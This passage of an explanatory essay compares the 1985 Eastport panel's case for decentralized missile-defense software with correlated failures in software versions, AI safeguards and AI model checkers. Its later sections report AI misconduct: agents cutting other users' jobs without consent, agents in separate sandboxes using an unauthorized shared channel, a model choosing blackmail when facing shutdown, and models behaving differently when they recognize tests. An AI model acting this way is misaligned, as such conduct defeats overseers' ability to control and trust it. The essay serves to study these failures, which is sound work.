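In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64 percent, a team whose members could message each other reached 30 percent, and a team that could not communicate reached 7 percent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent. Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of 4 to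 10 percent in teams of 16. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cut back or stopped other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. Opus 5 teams that had no message channel but could read shared patient notes succeeded more often than teams with a channel (81 percent against 69.5 percent in comparable runs). In a setting with group orders and bookings, messages often arrived too late. Users' special requests reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of completed runs, but that agent had the request in view when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 percent. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honored the request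 in 73 percent of them, compared with about 46 percent in reruns without the block.

These losses are far larger than the Eastport panel's 20 percent, but the tasks are different. The orbiting platforms would all have had the same goal, and the panel had counted on simple rules for choosing targets. Some of the teams in the experiments made up the whole loss once the researchers found the right rule. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3. With a shared budget, a team lead told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8, but not in groups of 16. Each setting needed a different remedy, which the researchers found by watching teams fail.

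Neither study tested the main advantage that the Eastport panel claimed for decentralization, which is that damage in one part does not spread to the others. A single coordinator that does better on average could still make the whole system fail if it malfunctioned, and neither group of researchers tested that case. The experiments do show that separate agents can produce a bad result even when none of them has malfunctioned.

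A third study, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), reproduced something very like double shooting. In one experiment, each of nine agents had to choose where to send a request, and the group could complete at most eight jobs. Groups built on OpenAI's Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, and fell to 5.12 when they gave all nine the same number. Google's Gemini also did best with different numbers, while Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice in every condition. For Sol and Gemini, giving each copy a different number was enough to spread out their choices without central control, but it would not correct a mistake that the copies had in common.

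## Judging the whole from its parts

The Eastport Study Group wanted a decentralized defense partly so that engineers could test one platform or one battle group at a time. If each part worked, the panel wrote, its "independence allows one to infer that the whole will work also". Independence means that one part's failure does not make another's more likely. This inference, the panel's main answer to Parnas, is sound if the parts are independent, but testing them one at a time cannot show that they are.

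### Sixteen hits in twenty tests

The panel reasoned by analogy with offensive missiles. If one type of missile was on target in 16 of 20 tests, the panel thought planners could use that rate to predict the results of a real attack, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

If missiles fail independently of one another, the number that succeed in a large force is very predictable. For 1,000 missiles that each have an 80 percent chance of success, the average number of successes is 800 and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 13. In 95 attacks out of 100, the number would fall between about 775 and 825, even though nobody could say which missiles would fail.

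Twenty tests are too few to establish the 80 percent success rate. With 16 successes in 20, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56 to 94 percent, so the force might score anywhere from 560 to 940 hits. Testers can narrow the interval by firing more missiles, and 160 successes in 200 tests would shrink it to about 74 to 85 percent.

Testing more missiles one at a time does not reveal whether they share a fault. Suppose there are two forces of 1,000 missiles. In the first, each missile independently has a one-in-five chance of failing. In the second, all the missiles fail in a certain kind of weather, which occurs one day in five, and otherwise they all work. Testers who fire single missiles on separate days would record about 80 percent success with either force, however many they fired. If all the missiles were launched on one day in a war, the first force would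 score about 800 hits, and the second would score either 1,000 or none. To detect the difference, the testers would have to fire several missiles on the same day or find the fault by studying the design.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a fault, an input or a weakness. Even a slight tendency to fail together matters in a large force. If the correlation between any two missiles' failures is ρ, the standard deviation grows from 13 to about 13 × √(1 + 999ρ). A correlation of 0.01 raises it to 42, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 127. With a correlation of 0.1, the share of the 1,000 missiles that succeeds is no more predictable than it would be for 10 independent missiles.

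If designers removed most of the coordination, as the panel advised, the battle groups would be like missiles that had already left their silos. But groups can fail together without exchanging messages. They might run the same program, share a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys, or all face a heavier load than anyone had tested. The enemy would also choose the conditions. In the example, bad weather comes at random, but an attacker who knew about this weakness would wait for bad weather, and the force that worked on four days out of five would be certain to fail.

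The panel knew of another reason to trust the offensive force besides independence. The United States had land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so if the Soviet Union found a way to defeat one kind of weapon, the others would still deter it. The panel hoped to give the defense the same protection.

### Building the same thing in different ways

In its chapter on architecture, the panel counted on different companies to make different mistakes. Building parts in different ways so that they are less likely to share faults is called design diversity. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, the NASA engineer Torres-Pomales (2000) gives the underlying assumption that software built differently should fail differently.

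The panel was less sure in its chapter on software. It described N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and a decision rule, such as a majority vote, picks the output. The panel recommended larger experiments with this technique and advised the SDIO to study how likely "highly correlated programmer errors" were, because such errors would count against using it. That warning was good, and it applies equally to the panel's own claim about companies.

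Parnas had told the Senate that spare copies do little to protect against design errors. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, notes in its abstract that the success of redundant hardware therefore does not carry over directly to software. The success of redundant software depends on whether separately written programs fail on different inputs.

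### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, had already run the kind of experiment the panel asked for. They presented their results in July 1985, five months before the panel reported, and published a full account in January 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

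Knight and Leveson had 27 students, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California, each write a missile defense program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The decision depends on 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given size. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

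Individually, the 27 programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right outputs in 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Given the failure rates that Knight and Leveson published, programs that failed independently would have done so on only about 126. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

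Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry. A programmer can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every test that the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers.

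The students could not have copied these mistakes from one another across the country, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. This suggests that people working separately tend to go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Soviet countermeasures would have been one of the hard parts for every contractor working on SDI.

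### The replies to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, objected strongly, as did three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after their first paper.

Avizienis argued that the students had followed a "casual programming process" and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Better methods might well have removed some. But the programs were already more reliable than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that had reported failure rates, and nobody had data showing that a stricter process removes shared faults in particular. Leveson and another colleague had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made versions fail together.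 The people who design the tests may overlook the same things as the people who write the programs.

The critics also pointed to a newer experiment in Los Angeles, in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. Among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was wrong because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The published papers did not report how often that happened. The specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programs had little room to differ. Testing after acceptance exposed five more faults, two of them identical. That sample is tiny, but it fits the worry that shared faults are the most likely to survive testing.

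The objection about scale was fairer. The programs had fewer than about 1,000 lines each, and students wrote them. Knight and Leveson conceded that their result might not extend to other programs, although their critics had also used students and small programs. The best evidence that the result was not a fluke came from a NASA-led experiment at four universities, which tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that the versions did not fail independently. Kelly, one of the critics, took part in that experiment.

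Neither experiment showed that diversity is useless. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million tests to about 40. But if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to roughly 1 per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

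Such overestimates matter most when the required reliability is too high to measure. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and no one can test a system for that long. Engineers can measure a much higher failure rate for each of two programs and multiply the rates, but this assumes that the programs fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify that assumption at such high reliability, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

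Some real systems run two programs and switch to a safe state if the outputs differ, so they rely less on the programs' diversity. On the Airbus A310, a computer that controlled the wing flaps compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected if they differed, because the crew could land safely without it. The Swedish railways turned signals red when the outputs differed. Both arrangements can still fail if the two programs make the same mistake, but a difference between them does no harm. A missile defense has no safe state to switch to, because doing nothing during an attack lets the warheads through.

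### The AT&T outage of January 1990

Supporters of SDI had cited the telephone network as proof that large systems can be more reliable than their parts, but on 15 January 1990 the parts of AT&T's long-distance network failed together.

The AT&T outage began with a minor hardware problem in a New York switch. According to AT&T (1990), the switch stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, and automatically sent messages telling connected switches to hold their calls. Callers would not normally have noticed this routine recovery, but closely spaced messages between the switches set off further shutdowns. As each switch came back and began sending its delayed calls, it disturbed others in the same way. According to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, this cycle ran through the network's 114 switches and blocked more than 50 million calls in nine hours. Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T.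 Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, reported that about half of all long-distance calls failed to connect for much of that time.

The cause was a one-line error in the switches' recovery software. AT&T had tested the software rigorously. It then loaded the software into all 114 switches in mid-December, according to a company director quoted in Neumann's *Cause of AT&T network failure* (1990). *Time* magazine's *Ghost in The Machine* (1990) describes backup computers taking over from the New York switch and then showing the same symptoms. The backups could protect against a broken circuit but not against this error, because they had the same faulty program.

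Each switch had worked for a month. A team that tested one switch at a time could have passed all 114 and concluded, by the panel's reasoning, that the network would work. The fault appeared only when several switches exchanged messages in quick succession.

The panel could have cited the outage in support of part of its advice. The trouble spread because the switches depended on one another's messages, and the panel wanted to eliminate as much of that dependence as it could. Loosely connected switches might have confined the problem to New York. But the trouble also spread because every switch had the same error in how it handled the messages, and reducing coordination would not have fixed that. If half of the switches had still been running the old program, those would probably have stayed in service.

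### Layers of AI safeguards

AI developers often give a model several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. They might train the model to refuse dangerous requests and have a second model screen its answers. If each of these checks misses 1 dangerous case in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. But if the second check misses 30 percent of the cases that the first one misses, both will miss 0.01 × 0.3, or 30 in 10,000.

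The second check is still useful, because it cuts the number of missed cases from 100 to 30, but that is about a threefold improvement, not a hundredfold one. Further checks may help even less. If the same 30 cases get past every check of a certain kind, adding ten more checks of that kind will not reduce the number. An attacker who finds one of those 30 cases can also use it repeatedly, and do much more damage than you would expect from the average.

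Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checks have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the rate at which both checks would miss if they were independent, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. If each check misses 1 case in 100, both miss 1 + 99ρ cases in 10,000, so a correlation of about 0.3 raises the number from 1 to about 30. Correlation matters more as the checks become more accurate, because the first term is the product of two small error rates and shrinks faster than the second.

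### How often language models share errors

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

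This last result is awkward for developers, who would naturally choose the most accurate models as checkers, but those models can still be the better choice. Two checkers that each miss 1 case in 1,000, with a correlation as high as 0.5, would both miss only about 5 cases in 10,000, compared with 30 in 10,000 for the less accurate checkers with a lower correlation. The correlation mainly means that developers can't multiply the two error rates to work out how often both checkers will miss the same case.

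The 60 percent figure measures how often models give the same wrong answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) instead measured how often they are wrong on the same question. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and by a standard formula the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

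The nine judges were 72.0 percent accurate by majority vote, and the best single judge was 71.8 percent accurate. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual abilities would have been about 94 percent accurate. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time. Some of these items were hard for people too, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 human annotators. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

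The correlation between every two checks is still not enough to predict how often all of them will fail together. Suppose that two checks each fail half the time, independently, and that a third fails exactly when the first two have the same result. Any two of the three are independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were fully independent.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among real models. 67 models from 21 providers all gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, but even 3 percent is above the prediction. Mistakes in the answer key could also make every model look wrong at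 once, which might explain some of these shared errors and some of those that Kim and colleagues counted. Even so, to know how often all the checks fail together, a developer has to run them on the same cases and count.

### Different models and different programmers

The obvious remedy is to use parts from different makers, as the Eastport panel proposed. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 models from five families judge whether simple claims were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But it barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. That rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the models' internal signals and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

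Those models made many errors, so much of the overlap would have happened by chance. If two checks each miss only 1 case in 100, the same drop in correlation would reduce the cases they both miss from about 37 to 27 in 10,000. Diversity may therefore help accurate safeguards more than it helped in this experiment, though 27 is still far more than the 1 in 10,000 expected if the checks failed independently.

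The results for computer programs are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. When five programs voted, the share of problems they solved completely rose from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That figure fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

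Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment of Knight and Leveson with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and asked each for versions in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. The two experiments compare as follows:

| | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
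| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program in a million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures that independence predicts | 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures when three programs vote | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but voting improved them only threefold, compared with about eighteenfold for the students' programs. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. The rest failed 416 times on average and at most 419 times, so nearly all of them probably failed on much the same tests.

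Most of these failures came from a mistake in geometry, as did some of the failures in the students' programs. Two of the 15 conditions involve the smallest circle that can contain three points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from different companies' agents. Ron and colleagues concluded that voting among AI-written programs is a useful engineering technique even though the programs do not fail independently. That seems right, and a similar conclusion applies to the Eastport panel's case for diversity. Building the battle groups differently from one another would probably have made the defense more reliable, but nobody could have calculated how much by testing each group separately.

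None of these experiments tested a full set of AI safeguards against a determined attacker. In such a test, the safeguards' failures could be less correlated, since a human reviewer and an automatic filter differ more than two language models do, or more correlated, because an attacker looks for the cases that every safeguard misses.

### Separate in design and separate in fact

Parts can also lose their independence by communicating when their designers believe they cannot. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working in separate sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate them. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research found that the agents had been using an unauthorized shared channel (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Treating the agents as 1,200 independent trials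 would have been badly misleading. If the correlation between trials were only 0.1, all 1,200 would provide about as much information as 10 independent ones.

The Eastport panel proposed to make the parts independent through the system's architecture, and the sandboxes were an architectural measure too. A diagram of separate boxes shows what the designers intended, but people have to observe the parts together to find out whether they are separate in practice.

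AI developers can test the whole system much more easily than the SDIO could have. Before release, they can send the same dangerous requests through all of a model's safeguards and count how many get past every one. The difficulty is the number of requests needed. A few hundred are enough to show that a single check misses about 1 in 100. To support a claim that two checks together miss fewer than 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 varied requests without a single joint miss. Multiplying the two error rates gives the same figure with almost no work, but it assumes that the checks fail independently, which the larger test would have to show.

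## Simulation and testing before use

The Eastport Study Group expected tests of separate battle groups to leave some questions about a missile defense unanswered. Midcourse coordination, for example, would be hard to test directly. The panel turned to simulation to learn how the whole system would behave in a war. It thought simulation could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional testing if the simulations were done with "unprecedented thoroughness and finesse".

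The panel wanted simulations to show whether engineers could make the battle-management software reliable enough, and whether its strategies could work against the attacks it might face. The government would then use the results to decide whether to deploy it. A simulator can run a great many battles, including ones that would be too expensive or provocative to stage. Tests of real equipment cover far fewer cases but are more realistic.

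### The panel's test program

In the panel's design, a simulated battle starts with a "battlefield map", the computer's record of where everything really is. Programs that simulate the sensors turn this map into a partial and distorted one, much as real sensors would. The battle-management software uses the distorted map to choose its targets. Other programs then calculate which shots hit and which messages get through.

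The panel wanted simulators at three levels of detail. The most detailed would help engineers design sensors and weapons, and might run orders of magnitude slower than a real battle. Mid-level simulators would run in real time, so that engineers could connect them to actual software and equipment. The simplest would run much faster than real time and test strategies in large numbers of battles. In its overview, the panel also recommended mixing levels of detail within one simulation, but in its chapter on testing it called that idea "not very practical" because the speeds differ so much. The simulators that could run the most battles would therefore be the least realistic, and somebody would have to check that simplifying them had not removed anything important.

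Testers would also damage the simulated defense by introducing errors and disabling components. The panel noted that NASA had found such "trouble-simulators" very valuable. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example from SAFEGUARD, the missile defense system of the 1970s. Its engineers had designed the software to tolerate certain faults, but tests of a prototype showed that they had prepared for the wrong ones. They fixed this in a few weeks by changing perhaps 10 percent of the operational code. This is good evidence for the panel's approach, because the tests exposed a mistaken assumption and not just a programming slip. But SAFEGUARD's tests against real missiles at the Kwajalein range used only one or two at a time, so they could not show how it would handle a mass attack.

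The SDIO had already agreed to pay for red teams, which would invent attacks for the simulators to run. At least one independent party would check that every part of a simulator was free of programming errors and matched the real system. Each software delivery would include a test plan so that engineers could repeat the tests after any change, even one that nobody expected to matter.

The most realistic part of the program was in-line testing, or testing components in their actual operating environment. Engineers would send data from a simulated attack to a real battle group, let its software respond, and simulate the effects of its weapons. The tests would use the real computers, programs and radio links. Before deployment, they would expose problems that usually appear only when engineers put the parts together. After deployment, engineers would keep running such tests on the satellites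 in orbit.

In-line testing cannot fully exercise the switch from test mode back to live operation. The system needs some kind of test mode because a satellite must not fire real interceptors at imaginary missiles. *SDS Software Testing and Evaluation* (Youngblut, Brykczynski and colleagues, 1989), a review for the SDIO, raised the related difficulty that a deployed defense has to be ready for a real attack even during a test, so designers would have to plan for in-line testing from the start.

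### Several simulators with the same models

The panel did not want the SDIO to rely on one central simulator. A single facility would have a "monopoly", and the government would probably classify its work and limit access. The panel thought the results would be better and more credible if the effort was not "kept behind walls". It wanted outside researchers, including academics, to help check the simulators, and it expected comparisons between simulators to reveal mistakes.

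However, it recommended "diverse but centrally-coordinated" simulators, so rival teams would not each build their own picture of the war. The simulators were to share models and abstractions so that they would give similar results for similar input. Common models and interfaces would also let engineers connect one simulator to another or swap them.

But shared models make agreement between simulators much less informative. If two teams program the same model of a Soviet decoy and get different results, at least one has made a programming error, but getting the same result doesn't show that the model is right. The common-cause problem therefore also affects the equipment for testing the defense. The SDIO could have reduced it by asking at least one team to model the enemy and the sensors without seeing the common models. Disagreements would then have been harder to interpret, but some would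 have been about the assumptions that mattered most.

### What the SDIO built and what its reviewers found

The SDIO began acquiring a National Test Bed in February 1986, the month it released the Eastport report. The test bed was to be a set of computer simulations for assessing strategic defenses without building them, with a National Test Facility as its core. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), the SDIO expected to spend more than $900 million on it through fiscal year 1993. By June 1988 the SDIO had fallen behind schedule in awarding the contract for the final phase, constructing the facility, getting access to computers, hiring staff and providing an early capability for analysis.

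The 1989 review is more worrying than the delays, which are common in large projects and do not show that the idea was bad. It is more worrying because the reviewers looked at whether anyone knew how to test such software. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, and consulted many of the leading researchers in the field. They concluded that the methodology for testing large, distributed, real-time systems was "still in its infancy", and that the defense's needs went beyond current technology. They warned that the failures Parnas and others had predicted might occur if the SDIO put off the problem until testing was due to begin.

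Some of the difficulty came from the decentralized design that the panel had recommended and the SDIO had by then adopted. When many programs run at once, small differences in timing can change the order in which they act, so the same test data can produce different behavior on two runs. Engineers can add code to record what happens, but the extra code changes the timing. The defense would also keep rearranging itself as satellites moved or were lost, and nobody could fully test every arrangement.

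Youngblut and colleagues were also unimpressed by ordinary testing practice. In a 1981 survey of twelve organizations that developed or checked software for the Defense Department, only one of the developers systematically tested whether its units of code met their specifications, and only one assessed reliability. The reviewers thought the survey still described practice when they wrote. They also thought too few researchers were working on testing to meet the SDIO's needs.

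The SDIO responded with a plan, described in *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, to develop the missing methods before the program's next major decision. The paper also lists similar gaps between what the defense needed and the technology its planners expected to have. In September 1989, nearly four years after the Eastport report, Brykczynski and Youngblut proposed goals for a common testing policy, such as consistency among the many testing efforts, in *An Issue Paper for a Strategic Defense Initiative Organization Software Test and Evaluation Policy*. The SDIO was apparently still deciding on its basic rules for testing software.

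Eighteen years after the SDIO released the Eastport report, the Pentagon still lacked the kind of simulation on which the panel's argument depended. The Defense Science Board's *Missile Defense Phase III Modeling and Simulation* (2004) reviewed the simulations of the Missile Defense Agency, the SDIO's eventual successor, which was building a different and more limited defense. The board agreed with the Eastport panel that simulation was essential, calling it the only way to test the integrated system. But it found that nobody was simulating, or planning to simulate, how the parts would work together at the level of battle management. Developers had built most of the main models separately, some of them more than a decade earlier. The board judged that the system-level models did not represent the components well enough "to provide confidence in model outputs".

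### The attacks nobody thought of

Better management could have fixed many of those shortcomings. A more basic objection, also raised earlier against McCarthy's simulated attacks, is that a simulator contains only what its designers put into it. Even when they know something matters, such as the effect of nuclear explosions on the sensors, they may not know how to model it.

OTA pointed out that proving a simulator valid can be at least as hard as proving that the program it tests is correct. It compared simulated testing to flight training. People learn a lot in a flight simulator, but nobody would license a pilot who had never flown a plane. A simulation of a nuclear attack is also harder to validate than a flight simulator, because its makers could not compare it with a real attack the way makers of flight simulators can compare theirs with real flights.

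The Bell Laboratories engineers who wrote to Congress about telephone switching made a similar complaint about a much better understood system. They estimated that newly installed software had about one error per thousand lines, and said that extensive testing and simulation could not find these errors. This is partly true by definition, since the errors had survived the tests, but it shows that good engineers with accurate knowledge of their customers still missed many errors.

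The panel proposed using red teams and several simulators, and this does weaken the objection. Designers are poor judges of what they have overlooked, and people whose job is to defeat the defense will think of other things. An American red team might even be more dangerous than the real enemy, because it could study the defense's software. Whenever it found an attack that worked, the designers would learn something valuable.

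A red team's results are much harder to interpret when it finds nothing. The defense may be strong, or the red team may have the same blind spots as the designers, since both would have learned about Soviet weapons from the same American intelligence. The Soviet Union would also have years to study the deployed system and build something new to defeat it. Youngblut and colleagues wrote that if the real threat differs from the specified one, even extreme reliability against the specified threat indicates "little or nothing" about how the software will perform.

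### What failure-free tests can prove

John Knight, who had run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, described a dilemma to the 1989 reviewers. If very reliable software fails even once in its final tests, it is not reliable enough. If it never fails, there are no failures from which to estimate its reliability. The reviewers correctly replied that the second half of the dilemma was overstated, because an absence of failures can also support valid statistical conclusions.

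If a system fails in each battle with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting through *n* battles without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. That value is very close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 simulated battles without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000, but not that it is zero or even 1 in 10,000.

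This number of tests is feasible for a missile defense. OTA had illustrated trustworthiness with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, which 3,000 failure-free battles would support. At half an hour each, one real-time simulator could run them in about nine weeks. If the software failed in one battle and programmers fixed it, testers would, strictly speaking, have to start counting again, which would be tedious but possible.

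Testing becomes impractical when the required reliability is extreme. For the aircraft standard of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three calls for 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Engineers sometimes try to shorten the work with reliability growth models, which estimate future reliability from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers remove errors. Butler and Finelli showed in 1993 that these models also require far too much testing at such low failure rates. As the software improves, the remaining errors appear so rarely that testers wait longer and longer for each new data point.

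In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how much a program's long record of success should raise confidence in its future. For an observer who starts with no other information, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours. More generally, its chance of surviving the next *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A year of perfect operation therefore gives about 99 percent confidence in the next three or four days, and very little in the next century. An observer could be more confident after the same test only if they started with strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a proof or a long history with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence was ever strong enough to justify a claim of one failure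 in a billion hours.

These limits weaken the Eastport panel's case less than people might expect, because a missile defense would have to operate for half an hour rather than a billion hours. The weak point is the assumption that simulated battles are representative of the real one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the real attack includes something that no simulator contains, and that the defense would then fail half the time. This adds 5 percentage points to the probability of failure. After 10,000 perfect simulated battles, the total probability of failure could still be as high as 5.03 percent. A million perfect battles would lower that only to 5.00 percent.

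A red team that cut the chance of a surprise from 10 percent to 2 percent would do far more good, reducing the total to about 1 percent. The panel was therefore right to want the SDIO to spend heavily on red teams. But the 10 percent is invented, and no experiment could have measured the true figure. Simulation could have given good evidence of how the software would handle the attacks that people had imagined, but not of how likely the Soviet Union was to use one of them.

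### Testing AI models before release

AI developers also test their systems before release, and they publish many of the results in system cards. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking. In others, testers put the model in an invented situation, perhaps with access to a fictional company's email, and see whether it misbehaves. This is much like the Eastport panel's in-line testing, because the model is real and only its surroundings are simulated. Developers also employ red teams, which can attack the actual product as often as they like.

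The rule of three also applies to AI models, and models that are widely used need more testing. If a model gets through 10,000 test conversations without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million conversations with the public would produce 30,000 failures.

Researchers have found a partial way around this. A language model's answers vary by chance, so a question that gets a safe answer today might get a dangerous one once in a thousand or a million tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic estimated this probability for each question in a test. The highest probabilities rose in a regular pattern as they added questions, so they could predict the results for up to about 1,000 times as many. Each test yields more information than a count of passes and failures would, because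 the method also uses near misses. But the forecast still depends on later questions resembling those in the test, so an attacker with a new trick could make it too optimistic.

### Models that recognize tests

An AI model can also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can do this. They asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. This means that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time. Human raters scored 0.92.

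Models sometimes say they suspect a test even when nobody asks. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model did so in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated set of behavioral tests. The model probably recognized tests more often than that, since a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them. Anthropic treated the result as a reason to make its tests more realistic.

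The problem continued in February 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described a brief examination by Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. Apollo saw no new cases of flagrant misbehavior. But the model talked so often about being in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further work, and it gave no formal assessment. I find this more informative than a clean result, because the testers said plainly that their test had stopped working.

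Recognition matters because models often behave differently when they conclude that they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut them down, and gave them the means to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It chose blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This correlation does not prove that the model's conclusion changed its behavior, and a model's stated reasons are not always its actual ones.

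*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI, provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a user needs. Across more than 180 test environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning also mentioned tests more often after the training. When the researchers altered that reasoning, making the model more aware of being tested reduced covert actions, and making it less aware increased them. So the improvement probably came partly from better behavior in general and partly from recognizing the tests, but nobody knows exactly how much came from each.

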